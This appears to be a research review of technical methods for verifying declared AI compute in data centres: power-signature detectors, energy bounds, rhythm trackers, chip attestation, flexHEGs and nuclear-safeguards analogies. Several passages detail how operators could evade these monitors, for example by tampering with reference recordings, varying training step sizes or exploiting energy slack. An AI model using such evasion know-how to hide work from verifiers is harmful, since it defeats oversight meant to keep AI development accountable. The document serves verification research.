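| Text generation only | alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | in alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation for the forest, text generation and idling for the threshold | missed all 188 episodes | no alarms |
| All declared work, plus 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | missed the hardest co-located run | flagged less often than before |
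| All declared work, plus about 4 minutes of training in the forest's examples | missed ordinary full fine-tuning | flagged no more often than before |

The result in the last case depends on the kind of training being hidden. Fifty windows of training, 7% of the forest's examples, hid a full fine-tuning run, which adjusts all of the model's weights. They did nothing to hide LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. The hardest co-located run to hide required training to make up 60% of the examples.

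Kimpson wants inspectors to witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot train. This again requires knowing what the chip is running. Scher and Thiergart's inspector would have to read the code and make sure that the chip ran only that code. But the recording is short, so the two sides could accept intrusive supervision that would be impractical all year.

A witnessed recording also has to span several days. When Kimpson used a four-minute sample from one day as the reference, the test flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. If a signature varies this much on one chip, a recording from the verifier's trusted hardware may be a poor reference for the operator's hardware, though nobody has tested this.

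A lack of alarms is weak evidence that a chip is running only declared work, so the verifier should also test the monitor on jobs whose nature it knows. When the monitor missed all 188 episodes, it also flagged only 0.17% of ordinary, undisguised training, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. But after the 90 seconds of tampering, it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and would have passed the same test. The test job therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden job does. This is hard to guarantee, because a state that has practised in private may have found a closer disguise than any the verifier can think of.

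### One alarm in nine hours, ten thousand times over

A false alarm every 8.8 hours seems tolerable for one chip. If 10,000 chips behaved the same way, inspectors would receive

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour

and the example data centre's 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day.

Even this estimate comes mostly from an idle chip. The chip idled for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for only 0.475. There were no alarms while it generated text, but such a short period can't rule out a high rate. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 6.3. The 95% upper bound is therefore 6.3 false alarms an hour for each chip, or 63,000 an hour for 10,000 chips.

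More recording could show, with the same confidence, that a chip generating text raises less than one false alarm a month. The verifier would need about 2,160 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm, which the example fleet of 1,000 chips could supply in a little over two hours. But signatures drift from day to day, so a bound measured over those two hours might not hold later. Even at one false alarm per chip per month, inspectors would get about 33 a day from the fleet.

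The verifier could wait until an alarm has lasted several minutes before acting. Kimpson found that requiring five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold still caught all 188 episodes, so the verifier has some room to be stricter. Requiring much longer alarms would let an operator run undeclared workloads undetected in short bursts.

An alarm means only that the current didn't match the declaration. The score doesn't distinguish training from other undeclared work, and the detector also flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates and discarded them. The cause may be an honest mistake or an unusual but legitimate job, so an alarm starts an inquiry, as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections.

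### Hidden work that looks like declared work

Kimpson didn't tune the disguises against the detector, and didn't include the one that worked best in earlier studies, which mixes LoRA training with other work. A real operator could buy a probe, fit its own forest and adjust a hidden job until its score fell below the threshold. The score might not need to fall much, since the hardest run's lowest score was only 0.017 above the highest plausible threshold.

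All of the hidden AI work was also training. Kimpson didn't test an undeclared model that alternates with the declared one in generating text. Two models of similar size would load the chip in similar ways, and the detector ignores the strength of the current, so they could be hard to tell apart. The violation that Cankaya considers hardest to catch, an approved model answering forbidden prompts, would probably leave the signature unchanged. Checking whether a chip is doing its declared work is therefore the right test for inference, but nobody yet knows whether it can be done by measuring the current.

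Baker and colleagues raise a related worry, that an operator might condense a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. The operator could then use the saved time for other work, provided that work's signature also looked right.

Monitoring a commercial service would require far more recordings than this experiment used, because the service might run dozens of models with constantly changing numbers of users, and each combination could have its own signature. A single forest accepted all three of Kimpson's declared activities, so the verifier may not need a separate detector for each one. But every new activity widens the range the forest accepts as normal. The difference between declared and hidden work was already small, and it is unclear how many activities could be added before the forest accepted hidden work too. The test also covered only one chip and a model thousands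 of times smaller than frontier models, while Scher and Thiergart considered whole clusters.

### How much work an electricity total can hide

The verifier can also compare the total electricity used with the amount the declared work should have needed, without looking at the pattern of use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives the largest hidden job that this comparison could miss.

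Comparing a chip's power use with its declaration is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sit and the chip's voltage. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for some 32-bit numbers. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

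A cheat can exploit this range. It runs the declared work with cheap values, lets the verifier assume expensive ones, and spends the difference on a hidden job:

hidden operations ≤ (energy saved on declared work + uncertainty about idle power) ÷ energy per hidden operation

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations in one second. In this hypothetical example, the declared work uses 42% of that capacity.

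1. The declared work is 131 trillion operations. An honest run could use up to 287 joules on them, but the cheat needs only 144, which saves 143.
2. The chip's background draw can be anywhere between 60 and 101 watts, so the cheat may gain another 41 joules by keeping it low.
3. The cheapest hidden operations, on 8-bit numbers, add only 0.51 picojoules each. The 184 joules pay for about 361 trillion of them.
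4. The chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden job fits into the 58% of the second that the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the hidden job equals 116% of the most the chip could have done in 16-bit operations. More declared work would leave less time for hidden work, while a smaller declared workload would offer less energy to save.

There may be no real schedule that reaches all of these extremes at once. The researchers therefore built a working cheat that used the same energy as an honest run, and it hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. If a verifier knows only the energy total and the declared number format, the most work that could be hidden from it is between 41% and 116% of capacity. Even at the low end of that range, the meter alone constrains hidden work very little.

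Rerunning the declared work helps because the verifier can measure its actual power draw instead of allowing for the whole possible range. The table shows how the upper bound changes as the verifier learns or assumes more.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden job, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| It also reruns the declared work, without knowing the operator's clock speed | about 100% |
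| It reruns the work and knows the clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden operations also cost at least as much as those in a real language-model layer | 7.1% |
| The chip's background draw is also that of a chip already loaded with work | 5.9% |

The second row is discouraging because voltage changes with clock speed. An operator that chooses its own clock can change the energy the same work uses by a factor of about 1.5, so the verifier learns almost nothing from rerunning the work. To fix this, the verifier would need clock readings from the chip itself, locked clocks, or an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, nobody can deploy any of these for verification today.

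The drop from 34% to 7.1% depends on an assumption about how much energy each hidden operation uses. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work, so the researchers measured a layer from a trained model processing real text in two configurations. The more efficient configuration used about 2.5 picojoules per operation, but an operator may find useful work that uses less. If the verifier instead assumes that hidden training needs 16-bit numbers, the 116% falls to 66% and the 34% to 23%.

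In the example data centre, the declared jobs account for 36% of the operations the fleet could perform at peak speed. Its chips are newer than the A100, and nobody has checked whether they behave like it. If they did, the formula would allow hidden work of 103% of capacity with the meter alone, 29% with reruns at a known clock speed, and 4.7%, or 1.2 × 10²³ operations a month, with every assumption in the table. The chip-hour accounts left about 10²³ operations unaccounted for, assuming ordinary efficiency, so even under the best conditions the energy total would do little more than support that estimate.

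The bound holds only if the declared work really ran, which the calculation assumes. An operator that declared useless calculations and skipped them could use their energy for undeclared work too. The measurements also come from the chip's own energy counter, on a system where the researchers couldn't set the clock speed. An external meter would include losses in power supplies and cooling, which widen the bound. The formula doesn't yet extend to a whole building, because the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among its chips.

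### Following a rhythm through a whole building

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building-wide meter that checks for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. This meter also relies on a declaration, because its alarm threshold assumes the building mainly runs inference.

The rhythm of a training run's power draw drifts as machines heat up or slow down, so a search at one fixed frequency soon misses it. In the simulation, the better of two such searches caught 98% of steady training runs but only 23% once the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. The tracker cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that follows the strongest variation, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training produces a strong, continuous path, but inference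 produces strong variation only at scattered times and frequencies, so a path that joins those points scores poorly.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Five of them, including shifting the rhythm to another frequency and mixing training with other work, hid nothing from the tracker. Random pauses between steps hid up to 24% of the five-minute windows, but training took 2.6 times as long.

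The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. This made the exchanges of gradients irregular without leaving the chips idle, so the operator lost no speed. The model learned less efficiently, however, because very large steps make poor use of their data. One version hid 55% of windows, but a small test model then needed 267% more computing to reach the same result. Over longer periods, the tracker flagged every such run within six hours.

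A milder version, which kept the average step at its normal size, hid 73% of windows and was the most effective disguise mentioned earlier. Watching for longer than a day would not catch every run that used it. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't tend to build up, so this test would never flag them. Most of an operator's attempts would fail, but an operator that could simulate the detector would know which rhythms to choose.

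Kimpson and colleagues would set the threshold for a real site from the site's own records of periods without training, or from artificial records generated from each reading. The first option needs the same kind of trustworthy recording as the signature check, but for an entire building. Power cycles unrelated to training cause a similar difficulty. The A100's power management, for example, produces a cycle that repeats 0.31 to 0.45 times a second. The verifier could keep a list of such cycles and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

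If batteries smooth out the building's power demand, a second meter on the batteries would still show the rhythm of the training, because they would have to charge and discharge in time with it. If the batteries are inside the racks, that meter has to be there too.

The meter must also cover all of the electricity that reaches the chips. In discussing the search for hidden sites, Koopmanschap and Barten note that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, that the size of the load alone doesn't identify a building as an AI facility, and that an operator can generate its own power off the grid. At a declared site, a generator wired in behind the meter would defeat both the energy total and the tracker, so inspectors would have to trace every supply to the machines.

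## Evidence from systems in use: chip attestation and nuclear inspection

In the experiments on wiping, timing and power draw, the researchers controlled the machines and chose what to hide on them. Checking a working AI cluster whose operator is trying to cheat would be much harder. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies needed to do this. The closest example to a field trial that they mention is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Anthropic took part willingly, and the pilot was meant to test a model without exposing secrets. It was not meant to find out what else the chips had been doing.

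People have far more practical experience with two related problems. Chip makers already sell hardware that signs statements about its own software, and nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking the declarations of states that might be lying.

### What a chip can sign today

Attestation starts with secure boot. When the chip powers up, it runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. That program checks the maker's digital signature on the next piece of software before starting it, and each piece then checks the next in the same way. Altered firmware fails the check and doesn't run.

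Nvidia publishes little about how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the GPU and its drivers. Attestation works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines its secret with hashes of its firmware to make another key, which it uses for signing reports.
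3. On request, the GPU signs a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of some part of its firmware or settings.
4. The verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate along the way has lost its validity, and compares the hashes with reference values from another Nvidia service.

A match shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia approved. It doesn't show what the GPU has computed.

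Attestation is part of confidential computing, which lets customers use a cloud company's machines without trusting the company. The customer's program runs in a protected part of the server's main processor and encrypts whatever it sends to the GPU. A firewall keeps the cloud company's staff out of the GPU's memory.

In a monitored data centre, the operator is both the cloud company and the customer, so the encryption would protect a hidden job just as well as a declared one. It could also make the traffic between chips unreadable to network taps. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator either disclose the keys only to chips it oversees or leave confidential computing off in normal operation.

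Some companies already use these features to sign records of individual jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's version, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software, code and data. The signature makes the record hard to falsify, but the developer can still run a different job without recording it.

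### A certificate for every job

Baker and colleagues propose making the records compulsory. Secure boot would ensure that the chip always runs system software that signs a certificate for each job, stating which model, code and data produced the result. The chip would also store a count of its certificates that can only increase, for example by burning a microscopic fuse for each one.

Suppose a chip's counter reads 4,200 at the start of the month and 4,500 at the end, and the operator hands over 297 certificates. The chip made 300 certificates, so three are missing. The verifier sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign along with the count, so that the operator can't present an old reading.

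There are other ways to leave out a job, and Baker and colleagues propose a countermeasure for each.

| What the operator might do | What would reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|
| Delete a certificate | The counter is higher than the number of certificates |
| Run the job with other firmware | Another counter goes up with every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware |
| Hold back a chip's certificates | The chip limits its own functions if it gets no receipt for them |
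| Add unapproved chips to the cluster | Approved chips demand a signed certificate from their neighbours |
| Disguise a model's weights as other data | The system software examines the code and the way data move, though doing this reliably is an open problem |

Compute accounting adds another check, because each certificate would record how many chip-hours its job took. If the operator deleted certificates, the hours on the rest would add up to less than the time the chips were running.

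With trustworthy certificates, a verifier could prove things that no outside measurement can. Certificates would distinguish two models of similar size, which may draw current in much the same way. A hidden job that ran in the gaps of a declared one would need its own certificate, so the verifier would rely much less on guesses about how efficiently the declared code ran. Certificates might also cover small jobs, which Baker and colleagues doubt power sensors or staff interviews could catch.

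But a certificate can't show what people do with a result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether someone wants to repair them or exploit them.

### Trusting the maker, the factory and the building

Whoever holds the key that signs the firmware can approve a version that skips the counting. Nvidia holds that key for its own chips, so a rival of the United States would have to believe that Washington could not get the company to sign such a version. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the maker's key and letting the verifier approve firmware instead. The operator would then have to worry about what the verifier's firmware might do with the operator's secrets.

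The factory could also build in a flaw. To check for this, Baker and colleagues would take a random sample of chips, strip them down layer by layer under an electron microscope, and compare the circuits with the published design. A chip can have up to 100 layers, though laboratories could work on several copies at once. Cankaya is sceptical and cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The layout stayed the same, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

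The building needs protection too, because people with physical access to commercial chips have repeatedly defeated their security features, sometimes on very small budgets. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Gu and colleagues show that outsiders can check little even on a working system. They tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main block of control registers, which hold the chip's settings and status. With confidential computing switched on, only 1,042 positions (0.02%) still returned values. Nvidia hasn't published what those positions do, so nobody outside the company can say whether they matter.

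They also found that the GPU and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands but not all the accompanying information. Someone who controls the server could watch the pattern of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Most bulk data appeared to be protected. The researchers tested only a single H100, because their system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. They did not test attacks that involve opening the chip, which a state that owns thousands of the chips could practise at leisure.

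### How the GPU clears its memory

According to the same analysis, when a program frees GPU memory in confidential mode, Nvidia's driver writes commands to fill that memory with zeros. It splits a large block into chunks and signs the commands for each. A security processor on the GPU, called SEC2, checks the signature, overwrites the chunk and signals that it has finished. After the last chunk, SEC2 also clears the caches.

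Someone who controls the server can read these commands but can't alter them without SEC2 detecting the change. The completion signals have no such protection, so an attacker could tamper with them. SEC2 cannot encrypt what it sends back, and Gu and colleagues could not work out why Nvidia designed it this way.

Protecting the signals would help Nvidia's customers, but it wouldn't give a rival state the proof it needs. Clearing starts when the driver releases the memory, and the operator of a monitored data centre controls the driver. If a hidden job never releases its memory, this procedure doesn't clear it. Even when the clearing runs, the only evidence is a message from firmware that the verifier can't inspect. Reading back zeros wouldn't prove erasure either, so the verifier would still need a proof of secure erasure.

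### A separate processor in a sealed box

Accelerators are too complicated, and contain too many trade secrets, for a rival to inspect thoroughly. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose putting each accelerator, or a group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a much simpler "guarantee processor", a combination they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Anyone could examine the design.

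In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The processor would check the work against agreed rules and sign the result without revealing the operator's data. It could certify, for instance, that a given set of chips had never run a training job above a certain size, which is a claim about completeness. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its signing keys and could also permanently disable the accelerator.

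The guarantee processor can't be very simple, however, because Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. To guard against a hidden flaw, they suggest using three processors from different makers and accepting the majority result.

As of April 2025, flexHEGs were a proposal with one prototype, which took detailed measurements of power use. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimated that once manufacturers began building the technology into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, that displacement would come between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

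Adding devices to existing servers would be quicker. The network card is the most promising candidate because traffic between servers already goes through it and data centres can swap it for another maker's. Four products with sealed enclosures hold the highest US government rating for resisting tampering, but they protect small cryptographic processors, whereas an AI accelerator is larger and gives off a lot of heat.

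Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes today's attestation technologies as a "patchwork" that could grow to cover a whole data centre, with the help of security cameras that outsiders can check. Aarne thinks this still needs research, and also standards, because states can't make an agreement about a technology that nobody has specified precisely.

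### Giving up on chips that both sides trust

Cankaya thinks the field should put very little effort into general-purpose processors or accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Even a perfectly secure processor would depend on other electronics to turn light in a fibre into bits, and those electronics could be compromised. Cankaya prefers the gateway design already described, in which each side checks the output of the other's chips.

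The best evidence for this position comes from nuclear arms control. Cankaya reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. One review of that work found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. A processor that can repeat part of a Blackwell chip's work is far more complex than the chips that succeeded, so relying on flexHEGs in an agreement between rivals within the next few years would be unwise.

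Petrie and colleagues don't need complete trust at the start. They expect early versions to have flaws and would back them up with inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. They are also planning over several years, while Cankaya wants equipment that is ready in weeks or months. Cross-checked taps show what went into a group of machines and what came out, but not everything the chips did in between. Without mutually trusted chips, the verifier would have no trustworthy signed record of that activity and would have to rely on erasure proofs, timing and power measurements instead.

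### Counting plutonium and counting chip time

Baker and colleagues based their four subgoals on a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The agency's basic method is material accountancy. A plant declares how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors compare the books with their own measurements:

unexplained difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

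Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. According to its records, it should have 520, but inspectors measure 517. The missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in pipes or lost in waste, or the measurements may be slightly off. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a difference of 3 is unremarkable.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what someone might need for a first bomb. If the error in measuring a plant's plutonium has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms and the alarm is set at three standard deviations, or 6 kilograms, inspectors would detect a theft of 8 kilograms 84% of the time. At a plant ten times as large with the same percentage error, the alarm would be set at 60 kilograms, and the chance of detecting the same theft would fall below 1%. Inspectors therefore also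 use seals and cameras. Petrie and Aarne think both could be adapted for data centres fairly easily. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

When inspectors find an anomaly, they first look for an innocent cause. They can ask the plant to explain, check its records, measure again and visit more often. If the anomaly remains, the agency's standard agreements allow its board to report the state to the UN Security Council if inspectors can't verify that the state has diverted no material. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone took it. Baker and colleagues add that refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

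An AI agreement could copy much of nuclear inspection. The approach works especially well for accelerators, because they are physical objects with serial numbers that inspectors can count again next month. On paper, accounts of chip time also look similar to accounts of nuclear material. In the example data centre, they have an unexplained difference of 72,000 chip-hours.

Unlike nuclear material, computation leaves nothing behind that inspectors can later check against a stock. If plutonium is stolen, the plant's stock stays short until someone puts it back. An hour of chip time leaves no such shortfall, whether the chip was idle or training a secret model. Inspectors can rerun the declared jobs, but they can't go back and measure the other 72,000 hours of chip time. Nuclear inspectors can also swab surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past work. A hidden job may leave data in memory,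 but the operator can erase it.

Nuclear inspectors can find out how accurate their scales are by weighing a known amount of material many times, but the largest error in the chip accounts comes from not knowing how efficiently the operator's code ran, and the operator can change that efficiency on purpose. A nuclear thief also has to get kilograms of metal out of the building, whereas the result of a hidden job may be a few pages of text.

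### Warhead templates

Arms control researchers have faced another problem similar to the one in the power experiments. A treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. In the template method, inspectors measure the radiation from one warhead they accept as real and keep the reading inside a sealed device. The device then compares the radiation from other objects with this template and shows only whether they match.

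The main difficulty is confirming that the reference warhead is real. If the host supplies a fake, its other fakes will match it, and the host can hand those over for dismantling while keeping the real warheads. Both sides must also trust the sealed device, and the search for electronics that both could trust had problems.

Kimpson's signature check depends on its reference recordings in the same way, so 90 seconds of training in those recordings was enough to conceal the hardest hidden run.

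Nuclear inspectors might be able to get around this problem by choosing the reference warhead themselves from a missile on active duty, since a state that relies on its missiles has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads. Picking a chip at random from normal service would give no such assurance, because a chip can serve customers properly while also running a hidden job. The verifier would still have to witness the recording, and would need a new recording whenever the operator introduced a model with a different signature, whereas a warhead's radiation changes only slowly over the years.
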